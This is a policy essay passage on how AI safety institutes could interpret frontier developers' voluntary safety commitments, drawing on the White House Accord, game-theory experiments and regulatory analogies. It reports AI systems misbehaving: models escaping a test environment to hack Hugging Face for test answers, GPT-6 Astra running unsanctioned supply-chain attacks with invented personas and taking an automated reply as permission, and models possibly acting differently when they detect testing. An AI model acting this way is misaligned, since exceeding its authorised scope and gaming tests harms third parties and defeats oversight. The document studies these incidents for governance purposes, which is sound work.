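The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. They had reportedly worked on their own for days, so even OpenAI's reading now seemed to require the misalignment safeguards. Critics also asked whether the models had reached "Critical", the threshold at which OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

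Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading OpenAI's models had crossed the company's own red lines. But he accepted that the phrase "of all severity levels" left OpenAI room to disagree, because the flaws the models exploited might not have included the most severe kind. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, when asked, did not say whether they had and promised a technical report. The article quotes neither institute.

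In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the incident. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, but not what AISI thought OpenAI's commitments required.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement. It goes by two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

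1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

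As reported, the accord mostly covers who checks whom. It doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must stop, whereas the Seoul signatories promised to set one for themselves.

Several of its terms could be read in more than one way. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes the phrase "robust internal controls". The after-the-fact monitoring that OpenAI described in February is a control, but auditors might disagree about whether it is robust. One might call it robust if it caught nearly every incident by the next morning, while another might insist that a robust control has to stop the model before it acts. Companies are also to "ensure" that their models do not hack. If "ensure" is taken literally, a single escape would break that promise, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed escapes or similar incidents before they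 signed. If it only means making a serious effort, a company could have several escapes and still comply.

No public body seems to be responsible for interpreting the accord. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices themselves, and each auditor will presumably interpret the accord for the company that pays it. An auditor who starts work before those standards exist will need a provisional definition of "robust", and may be reluctant to drop it if the client has passed under it. Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters it was very hard to have somebody "get into these models", although CAISI, part of his Commerce Department, exists to test them.

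The administration may be giving developers definitions in private. It already has a voluntary framework for testing models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the administration was not publishing the framework's contents. Private definitions might improve companies' conduct, but outsiders could not use them to judge whether a company had kept its commitments.

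Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text acknowledges that the measures may one day become law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation that leaves other questions of AI governance unanswered. If legislators later adopt the accord's language, they may well also adopt the meaning that "robust" has acquired by then.

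CAISI could help interpret some of these terms more than others. Its staff test models, so they could say which kinds of escape a control should catch and how quickly, but they have no special insight into whether a board committee is independent.

### Reasons for silence and what it costs

Confidentiality is one of several reasons for the institutes to stay out of such disputes. Developers share unreleased models and security details on the understanding that the institute will protect them, and Narayan relied on this when he declined to comment on access. But confidentiality mainly protects facts. An institute could say that a model open to everyone on the internet has been deployed, or whether an entry in a published table depends on autonomy, without revealing a secret. The date AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro is a fact, but it is hard to see how disclosing it in April 2025 would have harmed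 Google, apart from embarrassment.

An institute's scientists may also worry about their neutrality. If CAISI had backed the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might have suspected that CAISI's next measurements were meant to support that reading. This worry is serious when a ruling depends on how much risk is acceptable, which testers have no special standing to decide, but much less so when an institute explains what a measurement shows. CAISI could have said whether its tens of hours of testing met the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, and left others to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

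The lack of a mandate is harder to overcome. AISI's founding paper rules out calling a system safe or taking responsibility for its release, and CAISI has no instruction to interpret commitments. Neither limit clearly forbids an institute from defining a term, and AISI's guidance already defines terms. A ruling on a named company goes further, especially when a law such as SB 53 penalizes the company for breaking its own framework. If CAISI had taken a side in February, California's lawyers could have cited a federal agency's opinion in a case that CAISI had no authority to judge. A cautious director could reasonably refuse to issue such a ruling without instructions from ministers or Congress.

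Institutes also fear losing cooperation, because developers who give access voluntarily can withdraw it. Suppose an institute tests ten models a year, and its private advice leads developers to fix a serious flaw in five of them. If it rules against a company that makes four of the ten and loses access as a result, the public loses about two fixes a year. In return, the public gets a clearer meaning for one phrase, which the company may reject anyway. The loss would be smaller if the institute published its reading before any dispute arose, since no company would then be its target.

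When an institute doesn't rule on a disputed commitment, the developer's reading stands. OpenAI gave its reading of its framework in the document that accompanied the model, and it would probably have been in breach under the other reading. It then promised to write its preferred reading into the framework's next version. Critics had to argue from public benchmarks and an earlier model's record. CAISI had watched the new model work and knew more about the facts than other outsiders, but it took no part in the dispute.

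Developers can also use a silent institute's reputation to defend themselves, and an institute that lets others use its name this way is not really staying out of the dispute. When Google defended itself in August 2025, it cited safety checks "including by UK AISI" as part of its development process, although AISI had received the model only after the public did. A reader could easily have concluded that AISI tested the model before release and found nothing wrong, and AISI does not seem to have corrected this impression. Ministers did something similar when they answered questions about compliance by mentioning AISI's discussions with developers.

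A ruling from an institute would not always help a company's critics. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* that the framework contains no firm guarantees. If they are right, an honest institute would sometimes have to report that a company had promised less than people thought. In the Gemini case, it might have said that "deploying" covers an experimental public release but that the Seoul text sets no date for a safety report. Google would then have lost its argument about the "experimental" label, and the parliamentarians would have known to ask for a reporting deadline rather than a definition of "deploying".

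The institutes therefore have the strongest reasons not to judge a named company, and much weaker reasons not to publish dates of access, explain test results or define a term in advance. The accord gives CAISI a chance to define a term in advance. Before the companies agree on their own standards, or an auditor passes or fails one of them, CAISI could publish its view of what a "robust" control must detect or prevent.

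## How non-binding findings acquire practical force

If CAISI published a strict reading of "robust" in the White House Accord, on which a control must stop a model before it breaks into another company's systems, developers could ignore it. But such a reading can change what companies do in at least five ways, even though its author cannot punish anyone:

1. Developers might adopt the reading because each expects the others to, and one shared meaning is more useful to them than six private ones.
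2. A developer might copy the reading into its own safety framework. It would then break its own word if it fell short, and in California perhaps the law as well (SB 53).
3. An auditor, insurer or government buyer might use the reading as a test. A developer that failed could lose a clean audit report, pay a higher premium or miss a contract.
4. A legislature might let courts use the reading as evidence of what a careful developer would do.
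5. A legislature might oblige somebody, such as a minister or the developer, to answer the reading in writing.

There is experimental evidence that coordination works without pressure from anyone, which is more surprising than a company responding to a court or a large customer.

### Experiments on statements nobody enforces

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a busy junction where the traffic light has failed and a bystander starts directing cars. The bystander has no badge and cannot fine anybody, but Schelling expected drivers to obey, because a driver who sees the bystander wave another car on will expect that car to come. The signal creates a focal point, an outcome that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too.

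Law might partly work this way, but it is hard to tell because real laws also carry penalties and command some respect. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, the legal scholars McAdams and Nadler (2003) therefore ran an experiment without either. They recruited 103 students, most of whom played a hawk-dove game for small sums. In this game, two players choose at the same time between an aggressive move (hawk) and a yielding one (dove). A hawk gets $2 against a dove, who gets nothing. Two doves get $1 each, and two hawks lose $1 each. Each player wants the other to yield, but neither wants both to play hawk.

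The students played about nine rounds, each against a new anonymous opponent. Some groups received no message. In others, the experimenter used a spinner before each round to pick which player should be the hawk and which the dove. In the remaining groups, a student "leader", chosen by either a lottery or a quiz about a recent election, wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. Players were told in the instructions that they were free to ignore the message.

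Without a message, 51% of choices matched the recommendation the players would have received, about what coin tosses would produce. The match rate rose to 65% when the message came from a spinner, 74% when it came from a leader chosen by lottery, and 76% when it came from a quiz winner. The player who was told to yield would have preferred the opposite recommendation, but had a reason to comply because, if the other player was going to choose hawk, yielding would earn nothing and fighting would lose a dollar.

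The spinner alone produced more than half of the largest effect. Quiz winners had a reliably larger effect than the spinner, but the difference between the two kinds of leader could easily be due to chance. These results are encouraging for an institute that nobody yet defers to, because a statement can have practical force before its source has any authority. Players also began to treat the message as a norm. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated an opponent who played hawk as much less fair if the message had recommended dove.

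The experiment involved no law, and its participants were students who played for a few dollars and never faced the same opponent twice. An election quiz is also a weak substitute for an institute's testing record. A follow-up, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008), used a legal rule and added a second game in which pointing to an outcome should not affect what people choose. It asked 361 people to imagine that someone had stolen their cat and sold it to an innocent buyer, Morgan. Each side had to insist on keeping the cat or give in, without knowing the other's choice. Half the participants learned that an old court case made Morgan the owner, but that a lawsuit would cost too much and the authorities would do nothing.

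The two games differed only in what happened if both sides insisted. In the hawk-dove version, the cat went to a distant shelter that might destroy it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, it went to a responsible stranger. The table gives the value of each outcome to the participant and then to Morgan.

| Participant | Morgan | Hawk-dove | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insists | Gives in | $400, $0 | $400, $0 |
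| Insists | Insists | −$200, −$200 | $50, $50 |
| Gives in | Gives in | $100, $100 | $100, $100 |
| Gives in | Insists | $0, $400 | $0, $400 |

The rule gives a participant reason to expect that Morgan will insist. That expectation matters a great deal in the hawk-dove game, because insisting against Morgan costs $200 and giving in costs nothing. It doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where the participant should insist either way, because insisting pays $50 instead of nothing if Morgan insists and $400 instead of $100 if Morgan gives in.

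The results followed this pattern. The rule reduced the share who insisted from 44% to 27% in the hawk-dove game, but only from 66% to 64% in the prisoner's dilemma. The difference between those two effects was not statistically significant, so the cat experiment alone is weak evidence that the type of game matters.

In a second experiment, 92 law students negotiated an imaginary contract in which each side wanted a different remedy if the other broke the deal. The law's default was the remedy the student didn't want. When both sides preferred any contract to none, the default reduced the share of students who insisted on their own remedy from 72% to 42%. When both preferred no contract to one on the other's terms, it reduced the share only from 90% to 78%. This time the difference was significant.

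Both follow-up experiments recorded what people said they would do in a story, which may not match what a company does with billions of dollars at stake. In the cat experiment, participants who said they had chosen what they deserved almost entirely ignored the law. A developer that sincerely thinks its own reading of a commitment is correct may behave the same way. Nadler (2017) later stressed that group identity affects how people respond to law, so engineers might care more about what other AI researchers accept than about a government institute's view.

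### Which game developers are playing

Whether developers follow an institute's non-binding reading of a commitment depends on what they would have to do. Some readings only standardise a measurement. One developer might want everyone to report cyber results at 50 million tokens per attempt and another might prefer 100 million, but both might accept either figure if it lets customers compare their models. An institute that picked a figure would then have a good chance of settling the matter. The exception is a developer whose model would look bad under any common measure, since it benefits when customers can't compare models.

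A non-binding reading may not sway developers if following it would delay a release. In a hypothetical case, two rival developers each need three months to build a control that prevents break-ins. If both wait for it, each earns $3 billion from its next model. If both release at once, each earns $2 billion, because a few escapes damage trust in the whole industry. If only one releases at once, it earns $5 billion and its rival earns nothing. Each developer therefore earns more by releasing, whatever the other does ($5 billion instead of $3 billion, or $2 billion instead of nothing), and CAISI's reading of "robust" doesn't change these figures.

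Perhaps the race is closer to hawk-dove, because two reckless releases could cause a disaster or a ban that both developers would regret more than losing to a rival. Even then, the spinner result helps less than it seems to, because the spinner's message was for one player to yield and the other to press on, whereas an institute that interprets "robust" tells every developer to yield. A player who expects the other to yield does better by pressing on. McAdams and Nadler didn't test a message for both players to yield.

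The institutes' best chance of influencing costly decisions comes from developers' repeated model releases. In a repeated dilemma, each developer can hold back for as long as its rivals do, and stop holding back when one of them cheats. McAdams and Nadler point out that this requires them to agree on what counts as cheating. The residents of a bay could prevent overfishing by limiting licences, catches or fishing days, but they have to settle on one rule before they can tell who has broken it. Likewise, one developer may take "robust" to mean prevention while a rival takes it to mean detection by the next morning. The first will accuse the second of cheating, the second will think it has kept its word, and their mutual restraint may collapse over a misunderstanding that an institute's published reading could have prevented.

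An institute's reading would not be enough if developers could not see what their rivals were doing, or if one of them believed its next model would decide the contest. The reading also has to be clear and public, and must not compete with another focal point. McAdams and Nadler warn that an existing practice can remain the obvious thing to do even after the law changes. OpenAI published its reading of the disputed safeguard rule together with GPT-5.3-Codex, so any later reading from CAISI would have had to displace one already in use. The word "robust" in the White House Accord is a better opportunity for interpretation because practice has not settled yet.

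AISI can create focal points because it publishes its methods. CAISI can also create them, but not with a testing framework whose contents the administration keeps private.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

Where coordination isn't enough, an institute's interpretation needs support from others. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has relied on such support for decades. It investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent future ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, Congress made the Board completely independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974, and the Board cannot require anyone to carry out its recommendations.

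Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the Board sends, stating whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. PolicyRisk's *§1135 Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations* adds that the Secretary must include a timetable when accepting a recommendation and reasons when refusing one. The Board makes the recommendation and the reply available to the public.

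This duty doesn't cover the airlines, manufacturers, unions and others that also receive recommendations. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 for urgent matters.

Recipients usually do what the Board asks. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rate varies so little that the figures are probably cumulative. The Board has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. In 2025 it closed 67 as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable.

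These figures need some care. The Board itself decides which responses are acceptable, and a recommendation usually stays open for several years. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration and found that nearly a quarter had ended as unacceptable or had been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The acceptance rate also counts a small change to a manual the same as new equipment for a whole industry.

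In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a lock ring was missing from the part that controlled the plane's pitch, and recommended changes to the maintenance instructions. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part. The Board could not order the company to do this, but mechanics who follow the manual now act on its finding.

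A finding can also reach companies through an inspector's rules. After a fire on a New York ferry, the NTSB sent recommendations to the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society that checks ships against its own technical rules. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) records that the society began changing its fuel system rules and that the international association of such societies issued guidance to its members. Shipowners have a commercial reason to comply, since insurers generally expect a ship to meet a classification society's rules.

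The Board had far less success with positive train control, a system that automatically stops trains from colliding, speeding or passing signals. In August 1969 two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. The Board recommended automatic control the following year. The Daily Beast's *America Could Stop Almost Half of Train Crashes. Here's Why It Doesn't* quotes the railroad regulator, which replied that the frequency of accidents due to incapacitated drivers was "so very small".

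For 38 years, nothing compelled the railroads to install the system. Congress required it in 2008, after a collision that killed 25 people, and set a deadline of the end of 2015. DeSmog's *How This U.S. Rail Safety Measure Has Been Delayed for 44 Years* (2014) gives the early history. Congress later extended the deadline to 2018, and to 2020 for some railroads. By the time the NTSB (2021) announced that it would close its last three key recommendations, it had investigated 154 accidents that the system would have prevented. Several years before the work was finished, the Associated Press' *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* reported that such accidents had killed 298 people and injured 6,763.

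The same contrast appeared after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately on the Board's urgent recommendations that March. The final report, a year after the crash, made 50 more. Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, wrote in July that the country was "no closer" to closing many of the gaps behind the collision, and Congress had gone into recess without passing a final bill.

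The Board is persuasive mainly because it finds a specific cause, names who should fix it, and keeps a public record of whether they did. The Secretary must also respond to its recommendations, which makes any refusal visible and forces someone to defend it. But the Secretary can still refuse an expensive recommendation, and getting train control installed took an act of Congress and another 12 years.

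AISI has part of what makes the Board effective. When it found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI changed them several times, much as De Havilland changed its manual. But AISI gives most of its advice to developers in private, so outsiders cannot tell how often developers follow it. No minister or developer has a legal duty to answer either institute. Neither institute is as independent as the Board, since AISI is part of the centre of British government and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. A recommendation to postpone a major release would probably meet long delays, as the Board's recommendation on train control did, rather than the quick action that followed its recommendation on the lock ring.

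### The Highway Code

In British accident claims, courts judge drivers by a vague standard, the care and skill of the average motorist. The government's Highway Code for road users is more specific. Its guidance for fast roads includes leaving a gap of at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front. A judge deciding whether a driver was careful can compare the gap the driver left with that figure.

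In *The Official Highway Code* (2019), rules that use the words "MUST" or "MUST NOT" restate legal requirements, and a driver who breaks one commits an offence. The other rules use advisory words such as "should". The Code explains that breaking an advisory rule will not in itself lead to prosecution, but that courts may use the Code as evidence.

Section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988 gives the Highway Code's advisory rules practical force. Failing to observe the Code does not by itself make a person liable to criminal proceedings, but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on the failure as "tending to establish or negative any liability" in question. To "negative" liability means to count against it, so the Code can help either side.

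Suppose a driver leaves a one-second gap and hits the car in front. The injured person can point to the Code's two-second rule, and the court may infer that the driver was careless. The driver can answer that another car had just cut in. Bikelawyer's *Personal injuries Motorcycle accidents* (2024) stresses that breaking the Code does not necessarily prove negligence, and following it does not rule negligence out. According to LexisNexis' *Road traffic accidents*, courts start from the Code when assessing whether a driver was negligent. On the scale of weight used earlier, the advisory rules are at the third step, where anyone who departs from them needs a reasoned answer.

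The Code can also count against injured people. In a Court of Appeal case published by The National Archives, three men stayed near their car on a flyover after a spillage. The other side used section 38(7) to argue they were partly to blame because under the Code they should have moved somewhere safer. The court still had to decide whether a careful person would have moved, but both sides could argue about a published instruction instead of inventing their own standards.

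The section works because courts already had to decide what careful driving requires, and Parliament allowed them to use a specific public text to do it. The Code also has political backing, because before revising it the Secretary of State must consult representative organisations and put the changes before Parliament, where either House can block them within 40 days. That backing helps justify giving weight to its rules about how much risk drivers may impose on others.

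AISI has published specific advice, such as its five steps for evaluating safeguards, and could write more. But neither AISI nor CAISI has a statute like section 38(7) backing its guidance, and no legislature approves what they write. A British judge could probably hear AISI's guidance as part of an expert's evidence, but the party relying on it would first have to show why it mattered. Courts also have few opportunities to use such guidance because most commitments by developers are voluntary. The closest opportunity would be a case under SB 53 about whether a developer had followed its own framework, but that case would be in California, where AISI is a foreign government body.

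### NIST's Cybersecurity Framework

One voluntary text from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has already gained legal force. In 2013 President Obama issued an order on protecting critical infrastructure, such as the electric grid, from cyberattacks. NIST then worked with industry on the Cybersecurity Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines published in 2014. The Framework originally sorted security work into five functions: identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards. Companies could use all, some or none of it.

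President Trump changed this for the federal government in May 2017 by ordering the head of every agency to use the Framework and, within 90 days, to report on the agency's cyber risks. His adviser Tom Bossert said that departments would now "practice what we preach", MeriTalk reported. OMB, the president's budget office, then told agencies in memorandum *M-17-25* to describe how they would bring their work into line with the Framework. NIST had gained no new power, but the president could order his own agencies to use a framework that already existed.

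The states took another route, starting in 2018 when Ohio passed the first safe harbour law, which protects companies from some lawsuits if they follow a recognised security framework. If hackers steal a retailer's customer records and the customers sue, claiming that it failed to take reasonable precautions, the retailer has a defence if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to such a framework, according to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses*. The law lists NIST's framework first among its examples. It doesn't require companies to follow a recognised framework, but those that don't cannot use the defence.

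Utah, Connecticut, Iowa and Texas later passed similar laws with different levels of protection. Connecticut's law mostly protects companies from punitive damages, but customers can still sue for their losses. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* describes the Texas law, which covers only small businesses, as the weakest.

These laws also give NIST some control over what companies must do in future. Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick* reports that if NIST revises the Framework, a company that wants to keep its protection has to update its programme within a year in Ohio and within six months in Connecticut. NIST revised the Framework in 2024. The agency still could not punish anyone, but a company that ignored the revision risked losing its defence in court.

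The Framework spread because NIST had finished a general text that others could adopt by name, and because the president could already direct agencies and state legislatures could already reduce a liability that companies feared. NIST's official status probably helped, but it was not essential. The Center for Internet Security's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State* reports that the Texas law also recognises the list of security controls published by the centre, a non-profit organisation.

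CAISI is better placed than AISI to repeat this, because it is part of NIST, which wrote the Framework and which American legislators are used to citing. But it lacks a finished text on the main question. AI 800-1, its guidelines on misuse risk, got no further than a draft under the previous administration, and a legislature is unlikely to attach legal protection to a draft. AISI has finished guidance on safeguards, but no legislature or government buyer has made it a condition of anything. A safe harbour would also attract few developers unless they expected to lose lawsuits without it.

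Legal force did not make the Framework more exact, either. It describes the kinds of security work a company should do, but not how much is enough. Ohio's law therefore has to add other considerations, which, according to Quinn Emanuel, include the sensitivity of the data and the size and complexity of the business. AISI's principles for safeguards have a similar gap, since each developer chooses its own requirement. If a law protected every developer that followed them, a developer that required its safeguards to resist expert attack for two hours would get the same protection as one that required two hundred.

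## Dependence on developers and on governments

A legislature that gave legal force to AISI's principles for safeguards, as Ohio did for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, would be trusting the people who wrote them. So would an auditor who borrowed CAISI's idea of a "robust" control. A sceptic could argue that neither institute deserves that trust:

1. An institute that needs a developer's goodwill will avoid readings that cost the developer.
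2. An institute that answers to ministers, or to a president's appointees, will read commitments as they wish.
3. People give little weight to a reading if they suspect either kind of bias.

Both institutes rely on developers for access to models, and both belong to governments. If all three premises hold, their interpretations of developers' commitments will carry little weight, however good their science is. This can happen without anyone lying, because a tester who softens a sentence to secure access to next year's model may sincerely believe that she is protecting the public.

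### The need for developers' goodwill

AISI depends on developers' goodwill for early access to models and for other cooperation, any of which a company could end if AISI offended it. Developers switch off their cyber classifiers (the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests) for AISI, so that it can see what a model would do without them. AISI lists other joint work on its blog, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind, a collaboration with Microsoft, and attempts to defeat the monitors that companies run on their own models.

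If AISI chose what to publish based on that fear, it probably would not have released its findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests from before the model's release. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people's programs depend on. AISI asked the model to complete a cyber evaluation in a world simulated by other language models, and watched whether it would attack software projects outside the task.

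Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so on a smaller set of tests. Typically, Astra wrote the malicious code and invented people to submit it. Sometimes it had other invented people post supportive comments, or argued against reviewers who had correctly spotted the danger. It often asked for permission first, but the only reply it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as a yes, even after noting that no human had written it. After AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 on the ten scenarios most likely to provoke them.

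In its safety overview, OpenAI told customers that Astra was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". Someone who had read only that account would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in AISI's test, but Astra attacked more than four times as often. OpenAI and AISI could both be right about what they measured, since AISI looked only at cyber evaluations with the classifiers off. AISI also warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

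OpenAI and the public already knew about the finding. Gooding had described such behaviour in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* more than three weeks earlier, when OpenAI released the model. AISI therefore added detail and publicity to a known finding, which takes less courage than revealing something a company wanted to keep quiet.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have punished AISI for it. By early December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, again with the cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, once in just over five hours and for about $50 of computing.

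AISI has disagreed with Anthropic in public too. In October both examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during one of AISI's tests that summer. They agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they notice when they are being tested.

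The first premise would therefore be false if it covered everything an institute publishes. But it covers only interpretations of commitments, and AISI has published hardly any that say what a commitment requires of a named company. Either fear of losing developers' goodwill or the lack of a mandate would explain this. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence for fear of losing goodwill, because AISI did not say when it had received the model, though it needed no mandate to do so. Government policy on commercial secrets may explain that silence, but reluctance to embarrass Google explains it at least as well.

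Hiring from developers could have a similar effect. AISI reported in early 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Paul Christiano, the American institute's first head of AI safety, was a former OpenAI researcher. The institutes would struggle to test the models at all without such people, but a former employee may find the company's interpretation of its own promises more natural than an outsider would.

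Moves in the other direction are more worrying. AISI pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so a tester may hope to work one day for a company whose models she tests. AISI doesn't appear to publish how many of its staff leave for developers, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. The hope of a job might not make her testing more lenient, since a company that wants to find its weaknesses before criminals do will gladly hire someone who has already found several. It has less reason to hire someone known for ruling that it broke a commitment. If career motives distort AISI's work, they probably affect its interpretations of commitments more than its test results.

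### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 AISI lost its early access to new models at the American government's request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts the Politico report that made this public. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

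| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic publishes its safety report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model |
| 9 September | The press reports that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; President Trump meets Prime Minister Burnham in New York |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
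| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 28 September | AISI publishes its findings on GPT-6 Astra |
| 1 October | AISI announces that it can resume most testing after a pause of its own |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request |

The Politico and Telegraph reports were 17 days apart, but the restriction probably lasted longer. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release. The Telegraph reported the reversal 40 days after Anthropic published its safety report on the model.

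AISI did not get access to the next Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. This is unlikely to have been retaliation by Anthropic for the embarrassing account of Mythos 5 that AISI had published in August. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to include partners abroad. It also reported outside testing of the model by METR, which is American. The White House had made the same request to OpenAI.

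Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Opus 5.5 and the two new GPT-6 models were also affected. AISI could presumably still use the public versions, but it lost the time before release and the versions with fewer safeguards, which show a model's full ability. For hacking, the loss was smaller than it looked, because AISI had suspended its most dangerous cyber tests after an accident that summer and resumed them only about a week after the Politico report. It could not have run those tests on the September models before their launch even with early access.

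GPT-6 Astra is harder to fit into the official's account. AISI tested it before its release in early September, although the official described a policy covering every new frontier model. US agencies may have finished with Astra sooner, or the policy may have been looser than the official suggested.

This episode adds a dependence that the sceptic's argument leaves out. AISI does not answer to the White House, and British voters cannot remove anyone who works at the White House, but a request from one White House office was enough to cut off AISI's access. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the US government was already discussing with developers who should get new models abroad. The October reversal lets American developers share models early without running afoul of the administration, but it does not give AISI a right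 to those models (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. Its directors now have to consider the US government's reaction as well as the company's before publishing a strict reading of an American company's promise.

AISI can often interpret a commitment's wording without access to a model, but developers and journalists would listen to it mainly because it knows the models unusually well. If it regularly got access to models a month after CAISI or METR, it would gradually lose that advantage, and they would have less reason to favour its interpretations over those of any other careful outsider.

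### What ministers want

There is no public evidence that a British minister has changed one of AISI's findings, though outsiders would rarely see this happen. The timing of the GPT-6 Astra report suggests that ministers do not interfere. AISI published it four days after the Politico story, when its early access depended on both OpenAI and the White House. A government that managed AISI's findings for diplomatic convenience would have had good reason to delay the report by two weeks.

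Ministers have much more influence over what AISI works on and when it speaks. In its October statement on technical best practice, AISI presented the work as helping to deliver a commitment the Prime Minister had made at the United Nations on 22 September. When members of Parliament asked whether Google had kept its promises, ministers rather than AISI replied, and they gave no assessment. AISI could hardly have published a ruling on Google the following week. The second premise is therefore too strong for Britain, because ministers can usually avoid an interpretation they don't want, even if they may be unable to get the one they want from AISI's scientists.

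CAISI is more exposed to government pressure, because it is instructed to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. When it finds that American models are ahead, a reader has to ask whether it would have published the opposite result. The assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 is more convincing because AISI produced it jointly with CAISI. AISI had also just published a result less welcome in Washington, that Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

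Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker because it is not a product of either AI superpower. That seems right for comparing American and Chinese models. The argument is less convincing for judging American companies' promises, now that AISI has seen how quickly the US government can cut off its supply of models.

### American force and the licensing argument

CAISI still has no enforcement power of its own, but during 2026 other parts of the US government began deciding who could use new models. A developer that receives a bad result from CAISI may therefore also fear that the government will restrict access to its model.

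In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary process" through which developers would share models with the government 30 days before wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that the order ruled out turning this process into a "licensing regime". An earlier draft of the order had contained a much longer review period.

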